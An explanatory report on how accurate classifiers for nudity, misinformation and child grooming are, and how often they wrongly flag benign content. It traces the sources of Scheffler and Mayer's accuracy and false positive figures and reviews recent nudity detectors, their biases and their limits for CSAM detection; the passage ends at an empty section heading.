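# Accuracy and false positives of classifiers for nudity, misinformation and child grooming

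## What do these classifiers do, and how are their errors measured?

Content moderation means finding material that breaks the law or a service's own rules, and acting on it. Large messaging services carry billions of items a day, too many for people to read, so software does much of the finding. One such program is a classifier, which gives a piece of content, such as a photograph or a line of text, a score and uses that score to sort it into a category, such as nude or not nude. Messaging services and lawmakers want classifiers that recognise nudity, misinformation and grooming. Grooming, which legal texts also call solicitation or enticement, is when an adult builds contact with a child in order to sexually abuse them.

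All such classifiers make mistakes, but how many is disputed. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 119 papers on moderating encrypted services, put the accuracy of classifiers for these tasks between 70 and 97 per cent. They also warned that on private messages such classifiers could expose one benign message in 10 to 100. Accuracy is the share of all test items that a classifier sorts correctly. The figure of one in 10 to 100 is a false positive rate, which is the share of benign items that a classifier wrongly flags. Accuracy alone is not enough to work out the false positive rate, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from inferring one from the other.

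### One message through the system

*Outside Looking In*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), divides moderation into six phases: defining the rules, detection, evaluation, enforcement, appeal and user education. Once a service has defined what it forbids, its software can score a photograph, such as one of a family on a beach, and flag it if the score is high enough. A human moderator or another program then evaluates whether the photograph breaks the rules. If it seems to, the service can cover it with a warning, block it, suspend the account or, where it suspects child abuse, report the sender to the authorities. Some services let the sender appeal.

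Kamara and colleagues point out that detection, evaluation and enforcement may merge into a single step when a service filters uploads automatically. In that case, nobody looks at the beach photograph before the service acts on it.

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which developers read as an estimated probability that the item belongs to the category. The service sets a threshold, and the classifier flags whatever scores above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a tutorial for developers, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both emails go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if the threshold is raised to 0.95.

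Raising a classifier's threshold makes it flag fewer benign items but also fewer harmful ones. The sensible setting depends on what happens to flagged items. A service can tolerate a fair number of mistakes if it only blurs a picture until the recipient taps on it, but not if it reports its users to the police. Scheffler and Mayer write that machine learning may identify content with less confidence than comparison against a list, in which case a weaker response may be appropriate.

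### Matching known content and classifying new content

The simplest way to detect forbidden content is exact matching. The service computes a cryptographic hash of a file, a short string of digits that changes completely if even one pixel changes, and checks it against a list of hashes of forbidden files. Scheffler and Mayer put the chance that two different files share a hash at about 1 in 10³⁸, so false positives practically never occur. But anyone can easily evade the match by cropping or resizing the picture.

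Perceptual hashing counters that trick by giving each image a short fingerprint that stays the same or similar after small edits. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which keeps a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), adopted a perceptual hash called PhotoDNA in 2008, and services still use it widely. In *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, recommended that certain sites and apps also use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent.

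This tolerance for edits causes errors. Scheffler and Mayer report estimates of the false positive rate of perceptual hashes ranging from about 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100 million, the lowest being Apple's own claim for its NeuralHash function. Perceptual hashing also has a threshold, because the operator decides how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. In draft guidance of May 2026, Ofcom advises that a provider who sets the matching to catch as much as possible will probably need more human review, because the risk of false positives rises. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can alter a forbidden image until its hash no longer matches, or create an innocuous-looking picture whose hash does.

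Both forms of matching can detect only material that is already on the list, however good the hashing is. Kamara and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bursztein and colleagues in which 84 per cent of reported CSAM images appeared in only one report. Much of the material was therefore new, so a list of earlier finds would not have caught it.

A service needs a machine-learning classifier to assess new content. Developers train a model on many examples that people have already labelled, until its scores fit the labels. The model can then score a picture or message that nobody has catalogued. Error rates are much higher than for matching catalogued content. Scheffler and Mayer found false positive rates typically between 1 and 10 per cent across the machine-learning systems in their survey. Many of those systems filter spam or detect malware, so the range is at best a rough guide to classifiers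 for nudity or grooming, and the survey does not establish whether the best classifiers do better.

Nudity, grooming and misinformation mostly call for this kind of detection. A newly taken nude picture is not on any list of known images. A groomer writes different messages to each child, so Scheffler and Mayer assign grooming to the analysis of text and metadata (data about a message, such as its time and sender) and reserve matching for known images that circulate among offenders or go viral. A service could search for suspicious keywords, but people soon learn to misspell them. Misinformation is a partial exception, because the same doctored photograph may appear in thousands of chats. Reis and colleagues proposed in 2020 that WhatsApp store perceptual hashes of debunked images on users' phones and warn anyone who sends or receives a copy. But matching can't catch a false claim that no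 fact-checker has examined, and a rumour in plain text is easy to reword. In Scheffler and Mayer's survey, 71 per cent of the misinformation schemes for encrypted services relied mainly on reports from users.

### Counting the errors

To measure a classifier, researchers run it on a test set of items that people have labelled as harmful or benign, and count four outcomes. A true positive is a harmful item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. A false positive is a benign item that it flags, and a true negative is a benign item that it does not flag. A table of these counts is called a confusion matrix. Here is an invented example for one classifier that sorts 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items, first with a high threshold and then with a low one.

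| | High threshold: flagged | High threshold: not flagged | Low threshold: flagged | Low threshold: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful items | 910 (true positives) | 90 (false negatives) | 990 | 10 |
| 1,000 benign items | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 90 | 910 |

The usual measures, which Google defines in the same tutorial series, are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier sorts correctly. With the high threshold this is (910 + 990) / 2,000, or 95 per cent.
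- Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags: 910 / 1,000, or 91 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags: 10 / 1,000, or 1 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 910 / (910 + 10), or about 99 per cent.

Ofcom defines the false positive rate in the same way for detection technology. It also defines a false negative rate, which is 100 per cent minus recall (9 per cent here).

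With the low threshold, accuracy is still 95 per cent, since 990 + 910 = 1,900 answers are correct. Recall rises to 99 per cent, but the false positive rate rises from 1 to 9 per cent, and precision drops to about 92 per cent. The sender of the beach photograph, or of any other benign picture resembling those in the test, is nine times as likely to be falsely flagged, even though accuracy is unchanged.

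A little algebra shows how loose the connection is. Write b for the base rate, the share of harmful items among everything the classifier scans. Then

accuracy = b × recall + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate).

In the example b is one half, so a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy could have any false positive rate from zero (with 90 per cent recall) to 10 per cent (with 100 per cent recall). The false positive rate is 5 per cent only if the classifier errs at the same rate on harmful and benign messages.

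Accuracy is an even weaker guide to the false positive rate when a test set contains far more of one class than the other. Suppose a test set holds 900 harmful items and 100 benign ones. A classifier that flags every harmful item and half of the benign ones gets 950 out of 1,000 right, so it has 95 per cent accuracy and a false positive rate of 50 per cent. If only 1 per cent of items are harmful, a model that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate but useless, as Google notes. Google advises avoiding accuracy altogether when one class is much rarer than the other.

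Precision and the false positive rate are also easy to confuse, because both involve false positives. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that are flagged, so it measures the risk to an innocent sender. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which tells a moderator how likely the next item in the queue is to be harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so it can be far lower in ordinary private conversation, where harmful messages are rare, than in a balanced test.

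Many papers report other measures, such as the F1 score and AUC. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. In the invented example it is about 0.95 at either threshold, so, like accuracy, it does not show the ninefold difference in false positives. AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It measures how well the scores separate the two classes, but not how many benign items a service would flag at the threshold it picks.

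This variety makes published results hard to compare. Scheffler and Mayer's table of moderation systems lists two tools from the UK Safety Tech Challenge, a competition held in 2021 and 2022 for child-safety software that works with encryption. The table gives an F1 score of 0.979 for DragonflAI and a precision of 0.88 for T3K Forensics. A reader can't tell from these two numbers which tool flags fewer innocent pictures.

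### Encryption, and who learns the result

Whether a false positive exposes anything depends on who learns of it, which in turn depends on encryption. Many services encrypt messages only on their way to the company's servers, where the company can read them and run a classifier over them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the messages. Scheffler and Mayer's definition also requires that the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered the message and that both ends can confirm each other's identity. WhatsApp and Signal work this way. *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* (Klosowski, 2026) reported that Apple and Google had extended end-to-end encryption to chats between their phones over RCS, the successor to text messaging. *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (Wicho,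 2026) reported that Instagram would drop end-to-end encryption for messages, which had been off by default, from 8 May 2026. To check end-to-end encrypted content, a provider must run the check on the user's device or use cryptography that lets a server test a message without reading it.

Such a check has full client privacy if nobody outside the conversation learns its result. Scheffler and Mayer give the example of a spam filter. The provider sends the classifier to the recipient's phone, which decrypts and scores each message and moves suspected spam to a separate folder without reporting it to anyone. They put Apple's Communication Safety, which looks for nude pictures in children's messages, in the same category. A false positive can still be a nuisance, for instance if an important message goes to the spam folder, but the message's content stays between sender and recipient.

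Under partial client privacy, the provider or a moderator learns what the check has flagged, and nothing else. In one such design, the sender's app attaches a scrambled token to each encrypted message. The server can use the token to check whether the content is forbidden, and if it is not, the server learns no more. The designers want this exception to privacy to cover harmful content, but in practice it covers whatever the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. Each false positive is a benign private message that an outsider may read. The false positive rate is therefore the rate at which the system breaks the confidentiality of innocent messages, and Scheffler and Mayer warn that this arrangement could expose one message in every 10 to 100.

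Researchers disagree about whether a service with such an exception is still end-to-end encrypted. Kamara and colleagues say it is not, because a third party that learns only whether a message matched has still learned something about the message. Scheffler and Mayer respect that position but include partial client privacy in their survey. However, they reject schemes that send a hash of every message to the server, because the provider could then check anyone's messages for any picture it chose, such as a political meme. Of the eight proposals in the survey that dealt mainly with child safety, two offered full client privacy, two offered partial client privacy, and four left the choice open. Where detection relies on machine learning, Scheffler and Mayer recommend either full client privacy or significantly better classifiers.

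## Where does the 70 to 97 per cent accuracy range come from?

The range comes from one sentence on the last page of Scheffler and Mayer's survey, in an appendix on privacy. They cite eight works for it, but do not give a figure for any of them or a separate range for each kind of content. Their warning about one benign message in 10 to 100 comes two sentences later. The preprint has the same range, citations and warning as the published version.

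### The eight works

Five of the eight works concern grooming. *Toward Spotting the Pedophile* (Pendar, 2007) reported a pilot study on telling offenders from their targets in chat logs. *Learning to Identify Internet Sexual Predation* (McGhee, Bayzick and colleagues, 2011) labelled individual lines of chat. *Identifying Sexual Predators by SVM Classification with Lexical and Behavioral Features* (Morris and Hirst, 2012) looked for predators among a large number of chat users. *Exploring High-Level Features for Detecting Cyberpedophilia* (Bogdanova, Rosso and Solorio, 2014) compared offenders' chats with other people's. Mladenović and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on online aggression, bullying and grooming.

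Two works deal with nudity. Garcia and colleagues (2018) built an application that filters pornographic images and videos, and Hor and colleagues (2021) compared how well object detectors, which are programs that locate things within a picture, perform on pornography. For misinformation, the range rests on a single study by Hunt, Agarwal and Zhuang (2022), who applied machine learning to Twitter during crises. Most posts on that social network are public.

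All four grooming experiments used chats from Perverted Justice, an American foundation. Its adult volunteers entered chat rooms posing as children, usually aged 12 to 15, and worked with the police when an adult solicited them sexually. The chats, some of which are on the foundation's website, are therefore between real offenders and adult decoys.

The table shows what each work set out to do, with results for three of the grooming experiments.

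| Work | Category | Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendar | Grooming | Tell an offender's lines from a decoy's | Perverted Justice chats | – |
| McGhee and colleagues | Grooming | Sort each line of chat into one of four types | Perverted Justice chats | 68% accuracy |
| Morris and Hirst | Grooming | Find the predators among all users | Chats supplied for a 2012 competition | F0.5 score of 0.865 |
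| Bogdanova and colleagues | Grooming | Tell offenders' chats from cybersex between adults | 20 test files of each kind | 97% accuracy |
| Mladenović and colleagues | Grooming | Review the research | Published studies | – |
| Garcia and colleagues | Nudity | Filter pornography | Images and videos | – |
| Hor and colleagues | Nudity | Compare object detectors | Pornography | – |
| Hunt and colleagues | Misinformation | Monitor misinformation in crises | Twitter posts | – |

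### The upper end: 97 per cent

The 97 per cent figure matches the main result of Bogdanova and colleagues. They downloaded chats from the Perverted Justice website and kept only the offenders' lines. For comparison, they took 34 logs of one-to-one cybersex from another website and split each by speaker, which gave 68 files. They assumed the speakers were adults but did not check. They also compared the offenders' lines with everyday chat-room talk.

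The researchers trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary between two labelled groups, on various features of each file. Some features measured the share of words expressing emotions such as anger or fear, and another measured the share of "approach words" such as *meet* and *car*. To capture offenders' habit of steering the conversation back to sex, the researchers also looked for the longest chain of words related to sex in meaning.

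Everyday chat was easy to distinguish from the offenders' chats using only short sequences of characters. Cybersex chat was harder to distinguish from them, and for that task the richer features did significantly better than character sequences, reaching 97 per cent accuracy.

The word chains may explain why cybersex was harder. At one setting, the longest chain made up an average of 12 per cent of the words in offenders' chats, 6 per cent in everyday chat and 18 per cent in cybersex. A program that measured only fixation on sex would therefore tend to flag consenting adults ahead of offenders.

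The result is impressive, but each test was very small, with 20 offender files and 20 cybersex files. One file therefore changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and 97 per cent amounts to roughly one mistake in 40. The false positive rate is 5 per cent if that mistake is an adult's file and zero if it is an offender's. Even a test with no false positives would prove little, because a classifier that wrongly flags one adult conversation in ten would still have about a one in eight chance of flagging none of the 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

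The way the researchers prepared the files may also have inflated the classifier's accuracy. They split each cybersex log by speaker, which produced two files from the same conversation, and then picked 20 of the 68 files at random for testing. The training set therefore probably contained the other half of some of the test conversations.

The 97 per cent figure comes from a classifier that judged everything one person had written in a conversation, which averaged 3,618 words for the offenders. A messaging service that checks each message as it goes out has far less text to work with.

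### The lower end: 70 per cent

The source of the 70 per cent figure is less certain. The closest candidate is the study by McGhee and colleagues, whose abstract gives an accuracy of 68 per cent. Their program, ChatCoder 2, used hand-written rules to sort lines of chat into four types: exchange of personal information, grooming, approach (for instance, trying to arrange a meeting), and none of these. They then tried two kinds of machine learning, decision trees and methods that label a new line by its similarity to lines already labelled, but neither was significantly more accurate than the rules.

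Bogdanova and colleagues describe the same study differently. They write that k-nearest neighbours, one of those similarity-based methods, reached up to 83 per cent accuracy and outperformed the rules. Perhaps the 83 per cent was the best of several runs. A reader could take either 68 or 83 per cent from this one study.

Scheffler and Mayer may have got the lower end of the range by rounding 68 to 70, but the figure could also come from one of the papers on nudity or misinformation, or from a study that Mladenović and colleagues reviewed.

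If the two ends do come from these two grooming studies, they reflect different tasks, so the range does not run from bad classifiers to good ones. Random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time on average with four labels and 50 per cent with two. So 68 per cent accuracy in sorting lines into four types may be a better performance than it looks next to 97 per cent in sorting files into two.

Bogdanova and colleagues also cite a study that used the same method on two tasks of different difficulty. Peersman and colleagues (2011) trained a support vector machine to guess the ages of users on a Belgian social network. It told under-16s from over-16s with 71.3 per cent accuracy, and under-16s from over-25s with 88.2 per cent accuracy. These two figures span much of the range from 70 to 97 per cent.

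### Results that are not comparable

The other two grooming experiments fit the range even less well. Pendar used chats in which he knew that one party was an offender, and his classifier had to tell which lines were the offender's. A messaging service, by contrast, does not know which conversations contain an offender. McGhee and colleagues also used only Perverted Justice chats. Neither study included conversations between innocent people, so neither could measure how often a classifier would flag them.

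Morris and Hirst came closer to the real problem. They entered PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), a competition in which programs had to pick out the predators among all the users in a collection of chats. Their program came fourth, with an F0.5 score of 0.865. This score is a relative of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision than to recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

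An F0.5 score of 0.865 combines precision and recall, and cannot be read as an accuracy of 86.5 per cent. A classifier with 95 per cent precision and 64 per cent recall scores about 0.87 but misses more than a third of the predators. One with 85 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall gets about the same score and misses only 7 per cent.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure here, because fewer than 4 per cent of the users were predators, according to Bogdanova and colleagues. A program that flagged nobody would have been more than 96 per cent accurate, which is almost the top of Scheffler and Mayer's range.

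### Where "one in 10 to 100" comes from

Scheffler and Mayer's warning about benign messages has a different source from the accuracy range, although the two appear close together. An accuracy of 70 to 97 per cent means that 3 to 30 per cent of the answers are wrong. If a classifier erred equally often on harmful and benign items, it would flag between one benign item in 33 and one in 3, which is worse than they warn of.

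The warning matches the range of false positive rates for machine learning in a table in the main part of their paper. According to the caption, the ends of that range are the first and third quartiles of the results from their own literature search, rounded to one significant figure. Rounding aside, about a quarter of the systems therefore had a false positive rate below 1 in 100 and about a quarter had one above 1 in 10, so the figures are not a best and a worst case.

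In August 2022, Scheffler and Mayer searched mainly computer science and cryptography venues for terms such as "content moderation", "CSAM", "malware", "misinformation", "pornography" and "spam". Grooming was not among their search terms. From more than 5,000 papers, they selected 119 that described a moderation system for an encrypted or private setting. None of the eight works behind the accuracy range is among the 119, so the two ranges come from separate sets of papers.

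About 24 per cent of the selected papers, or roughly 29, used machine learning. Of all the selected papers, 26 concern spam, 20 concern malware, phishing or unsafe websites, six concern misinformation and two concern nudity. Many of the rest are about monitoring corporate networks.

Scheffler and Mayer list a single performance score for each system, but the type of score varies. They list an accuracy of 99 per cent for Pretzel, a spam filter for encrypted email, and a precision of 98 per cent for a nudity detector by Pandey and colleagues. The false positive rates they list vary widely, with 17.9 per cent for a spam message filter by Resende and colleagues and 0.7 per cent for a phishing email detector by Verma and colleagues. They list no measured false positive rates for nudity, misinformation or grooming. They also don't explain in the caption how they treated papers that reported only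 accuracy or precision when calculating the quartiles.

The figure of one in 10 to 100 is therefore for machine-learning filters in general, and Scheffler and Mayer applied it to private messages. The warning is still sound about scale. Even at the lower figure of 1 in 100, they expect very large numbers of false positives every day on a service the size of WhatsApp.

### The authors' own caveats

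Scheffler and Mayer searched only for papers that mention encryption or privacy, and they write that a full search of the literature on classifying text and images was beyond their scope. Their search would have missed a good nudity classifier whose developers never mentioned privacy. They did not present either figure as the accuracy of the best available software.

They also leave to further work the question of whether even the best classifiers produce more false positives than perceptual hashing. For the most serious material, such as CSAM, they say the common consensus is that classifiers do, "at least for now", citing a 2022 paper by Levy and Robinson. The limits of the search and the call for further work appear in the main text, many pages before the appendix with the accuracy range, so anyone who quotes only the appendix leaves out these caveats.

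The evidence is also old, which is another reason for caution. The four grooming experiments date from 2007 to 2014 and relied on word patterns, hand-written rules and features the researchers chose themselves. The newest of the eight works appeared in 2022. Scheffler and Mayer ran their search that August, a few months before the release of ChatGPT brought large language models into wide use. Their range covers what a handful of earlier studies reported, and it cannot show how accurate a classifier is in 2026.

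## How accurately can software detect nudity?

The range of 70 to 97 per cent comes from two nudity studies, by Garcia and colleagues (2018) and Hor and colleagues (2021). Researchers have since tested newer programs, often on harder pictures, with even more varied results. NudeNet, a free program that many researchers use, wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of benign pictures in one test and about half in another. Most of that difference probably arose because the tests used different benign pictures.

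### From skin colour to vision-language models

The earliest programs labelled each pixel as skin or not according to its colour, and flagged a picture if skin made up more than a fixed share of it (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*). This method doesn't distinguish nudity from other bare skin, so it tends to flag people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies. Its results also change with the lighting and the person's skin colour.

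Convolutional neural networks replaced these rules. Such a network slides small filters across the picture. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers respond to larger shapes such as limbs. A final layer turns the responses into one score for the whole picture. The network learns the filters during training. Yahoo's Open NSFW ("not safe for work"), from 2016, and the dating app Bumble's Private Detector both work this way.

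*Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (He, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer design, the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. The best versions distinguished clean pictures from pornographic ones with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. When the researchers added a third class, suggestive pictures with no obvious exposure of sexual organs, accuracy fell to about 90 per cent. Most models classified fewer than half of the suggestive pictures correctly.

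A body-part detector shows what it found in a picture, which a single score for the whole picture does not. NudeNet, for example, draws a box around each body part it finds and labels it with a name and a confidence score. Whoever runs the detector then decides which parts count as nudity, and above what score.

Those two decisions can matter as much as the network itself. *ScaleErasure* (2026), a study of how to stop image generators from producing nudes, lists 1,042 NudeNet detections under nudity in the output of an unmodified generator. Of these, 485 were armpits and 195 were bellies. Only 303, or 29 per cent, were female breasts, buttocks or genitals.

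Thresholds vary just as much. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows the custom of each benchmark, so it uses a threshold of 0.45 in some experiments and 0.6 in others, and counts bare buttocks and male chests as nudity in some tests but not in another. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.8 because NudeNet has a high false positive rate at lower settings. Some studies also use the name NudeNet for a whole-image classifier from the same project. A NudeNet result is therefore hard to interpret without the version, the list of body parts and the threshold.

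The newest method is to ask a vision-language model, which takes a picture and written instructions and answers in words. A service can change its rules by rewriting the instructions, without training a new classifier. Some of these models are general-purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while developers have adapted others for moderation, such as LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2. Safety training can stop general-purpose models from answering. *VModA* (2025) reports that several often refused to judge pornography, although GPT-4o rarely refused. It concludes that the models were not yet accurate enough for practical use without further help.

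### Recent tests

*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) compared several free classifiers, each at its default settings, on 683 sexual and 371 safe images. The researchers work for the company that makes KidsNanny, a moderation system for children's safety, so the score for that product comes from its own developer. The false positive rates in this table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

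| Classifier | Method | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI | Whole-image score | 59% | 41% | 7% |
| Freepik | Whole-image score | 77% | 76% | 21% |
| LlavaGuard | Vision-language model | 80% | 83% | 25% |
| Adam-ViT | Whole-image score | 69% | 68% | 29% |
| KidsNanny (developer's figure) | Several methods combined | 81% | 89% | 33% |
| NudeNet | Body-part detector | 68% | 78% | 51% |

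Here too, a more accurate program does not necessarily produce fewer false positives. FalconsAI was the least accurate program in the table and had by far the lowest false positive rate, but it missed 59 per cent of the sexual images. KidsNanny was the most accurate but wrongly flagged a third of the safe images. Its second stage, which reads any text in the picture and passes it to a language model, removed only 10 of 133 false positives.

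The F1 score is no better a guide. Because 65 per cent of the test images were sexual, a program that flagged every image would score 0.79, higher than NudeNet's 0.76.

Except for FalconsAI's, these false positive rates are far above the 1 to 10 per cent that Scheffler and Mayer found for machine learning in general. The main reason is probably how the test images were selected. They come from *UnsafeBench*, for which Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for unsafe keywords and then labelled the results by hand. Even the "safe" images therefore turned up in a search for something unsafe, and many closely resemble unsafe ones. Some of the apparent errors may also be matters of opinion, because agreement between the labellers, across all the kinds of unsafe image in the collection, was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

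The same classifiers do much better on easy pictures. Panchal and colleagues also ran them on 11,685 photographs from a collection that leaves out people, and each wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent. Photographs of everyday life with people in them need not be much harder. In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) describe a classifier they trained at NASK, a Polish research institute. It was 99.2 per cent accurate on such photographs, none of which was sexual, so its false positive rate was about 0.8 per cent. However, its training material included other photographs from the same collection, which probably helped.

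An ordinary user's risk of a false alarm depends on what they photograph. A good classifier should wrongly flag about one in 100 or fewer pictures of landscapes, meals and fully dressed friends, which is the low end of the range Scheffler and Mayer warn of. It can wrongly flag between one in 14 and one in two pictures that resemble nudes. No published test appears to use a random sample of private messages, which would show how common each kind of picture is.

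Detectors can also miss nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested one on pictures chosen for their obvious nudity. The detector missed 21 to 25 per cent of the exposed body parts in two sets of existing images and 12 per cent in generated ones.

Vision-language models are better at following context, but they still often misjudge nudity. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that may be permissible under one service's policy and forbidden under another's. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were only 51 to 56 per cent accurate on nudity under policies for everyday services, but 88 to 94 per cent accurate under a policy for medical settings. These models were on sale by mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

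Both figures depend on how many of the pictures broke the policy. A small model that flagged almost nothing in this test scored 17 per cent on the everyday nudity cases, which implies that more than four fifths of those pictures broke the policy. Most of the commercial models' errors there must therefore have been misses, so their low accuracy does not indicate a high false positive rate. In the medical cases, nearly all the pictures were permissible, and another small model scored 97 per cent without correctly flagging anything, higher than all three commercial models. Human judges agreed with the labels in 88 to 90 per cent of cases across all the topics in the test.

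Large models are also slow, which limits their use. Panchal and colleagues found that LlavaGuard, a large model, took about 4 seconds per picture, while the smaller FalconsAI took 0.007 seconds on the same hardware.

### Which benign pictures set off the classifiers

Art is the best-documented case. Riccio and colleagues obtained 143 contemporary artworks from a group that campaigns against online censorship. All depict nudity, and social media platforms had removed every one. NudeNet's whole-image classifier flagged 35 per cent of them, a version of Yahoo's Open NSFW flagged 48 per cent, and Bumble's Private Detector flagged 22 per cent. On 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, the rates were 8, 36 and 7 per cent.

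Bumble's classifier flagged the least art because it was more permissive, not because it was better at recognising art. It caught only 72 per cent of pornographic pictures from Reddit, while the other two classifiers caught about 95 per cent.

Riccio and colleagues count every flagged artwork as a false positive because they assume that artistic nudes are safe. But a program built only to detect naked bodies is correct when it flags a nude by Titian. Many so-called false positives for nudity occur because the classifier correctly detects nudity when the service needs to detect something else, such as pornography.

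The same goes for medical photographs. In Song and colleagues' test, the three commercial models misclassified about 6 to 12 per cent of the medical pictures. Nearly all of those pictures were permissible, so a good part of the errors must have been false positives. There seem to be no separate error rates for breastfeeding photographs, but a detector that counts every exposed female breast as nudity will tend to flag them.

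Nudity detectors no longer rely on skin-colour rules, but they still misclassify swimwear. *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (2024) shows that a widely used detector confuses bikini pictures with explicit ones. It adds that some cultures consider such pictures explicit, so one setting will not suit every country.

AI-generated pictures and drawings cause both false positives and false negatives. Qu and colleagues found that NudeNet's F1 score on sexual images fell from 0.65 for real photographs to 0.60 for AI-generated ones, and that the score of the filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion fell from 0.83 to 0.73. They noticed two features of the generated pictures among the mistakes, an artistic style and a grid layout of several small pictures.

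They then tested whether these features caused the errors. They took photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly and separately redrew them in an increasingly strong oil-painting style and rearranged them into grids of up to 16 pieces. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the alterations increased. The experiment was small, with only 17 originals left after they removed altered pictures whose content had changed. Training data also seems to matter, since one classifier trained only on AI-generated images did better on such images (0.82) than on real photographs (0.69).

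*VisualErase* (2026), another study of image generators, found the opposite error. At a threshold of 0.45, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 generated pictures in which a stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy. The flagged pictures included blurred shapes, male torsos, covered bodies, suits of armour and puppets. A few of the 36 may have been real nudes, because the stricter check missed 4 of 19 positive pictures in a trial. It wrongly flagged none of the trial's 64 negative pictures.

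### Differences by sex and skin tone

Riccio and colleagues compared how often classifiers wrongly flagged female and male nudes from WikiArt. NudeNet flagged 8.3 per cent of the female nudes and 5.5 per cent of the male ones, and Bumble's classifier flagged 7.7 and 4.5 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant. The version of Yahoo's classifier they tested flagged female and male nudes at about the same rate, so the bias is not inevitable, but that rate was much higher, at about 35 per cent.

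Of the 81 artworks that all three classifiers flagged, 75 show at least one woman, partly because the collection has about four times as many female as male nudes. Even an unbiased classifier would have flagged mostly women.

Part of the difference between the sexes comes from the rules for what counts as nudity, not from errors. Under one common NudeNet setting, an exposed female breast counts as nudity and a bare male chest does not. Under another, both count, which is one reason male torsos cause false positives.

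A detector's bias is hard to measure from flag rates alone. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran a nudity detector over AI-generated portraits and compared the flag rates by gender and race. A higher rate for one group could mean that the generator depicts that group nude more often, that the detector is biased, or both. According to the study, such detectors tend to flag women more than men.

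There seem to be no measured error rates by skin tone. According to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, University of Bristol researchers found that existing tools for detecting CSAM often perform worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds. They traced this largely to training data with too little variety in ethnicity, gender and age, and pointed out that no diverse benchmark exists for comparing the tools. Their main concern was missed victims. It is still unclear whether innocent people with darker skin face more false positives.

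### Why a nudity classifier cannot recognise CSAM

A warning on the user's own phone, such as Apple's or Instagram's, only needs to detect nudity. A search for unknown CSAM must also assess how old the people in the picture are and whether the picture is sexual in context.

Nudity is a poor guide to whether an image is sexually explicit. Gutfeter and colleagues worked with 7,688 images labelled by experts at a Polish hotline, most of them originally reported by internet users. Genitals or the anal area were visible in 9 per cent of the images that the experts judged not to be sexually explicit, such as pictures of bathing children and nudist beaches. Neither was visible in 12 per cent of the images of sexual activity. A detector that looks only for these body parts would therefore wrongly flag many images that are not explicit and miss many that show sexual activity. The researchers' own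 detector also mistook armpits, lips and fingers for genitals.

The researchers therefore used one classifier to detect sexually explicit pictures and a separate program to estimate age. The explicitness classifier was 90 per cent accurate on the hotline's images, a respectable result given that over two fifths of the non-explicit images contained nudity or mild erotica. An early version wrongly flagged photographs of people eating, close-ups of hands, and scenes with a bed. The researchers dealt with those errors by adding more everyday photographs to the training data.

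When the researchers trained the classifier only on adult pornography and everyday photographs, its accuracy on the hotline's images fell from 90 to 71 per cent. Most developers have nothing else to train on, because possessing CSAM is illegal for almost everyone. Even the researchers at NASK could not look at the illegal images, so they sent their programs to an isolated server and received only summary results. The hotline's material also has gaps. Boys made up only 3 per cent of the people marked in the images, compared with 45 per cent for girls.

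Software also makes errors when judging whether a picture shows a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested ways to find pictures of children among ordinary captioned pictures from the web, so that they could be removed from the training data of image generators. One of the best methods found 94 per cent of the pictures with a child but also flagged 35 per cent of those without one. Only about a third of the flagged pictures showed a child. That may be acceptable for cleaning up training data, because wrongly discarding a picture harms nobody.

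Requiring both tests to agree removes many false positives, since the explicitness classifier and the age estimator would both have to misclassify a landscape, for example. But the requirement gives little protection to the people most at risk of a false report. A family's bath photograph does show a child, so avoiding a false report depends entirely on the explicitness classifier. For a nude selfie by a young-looking adult, it depends entirely on the age estimate. No classifier can determine from the pixels alone why someone took a picture or who agreed to it being sent.

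### What developers publish

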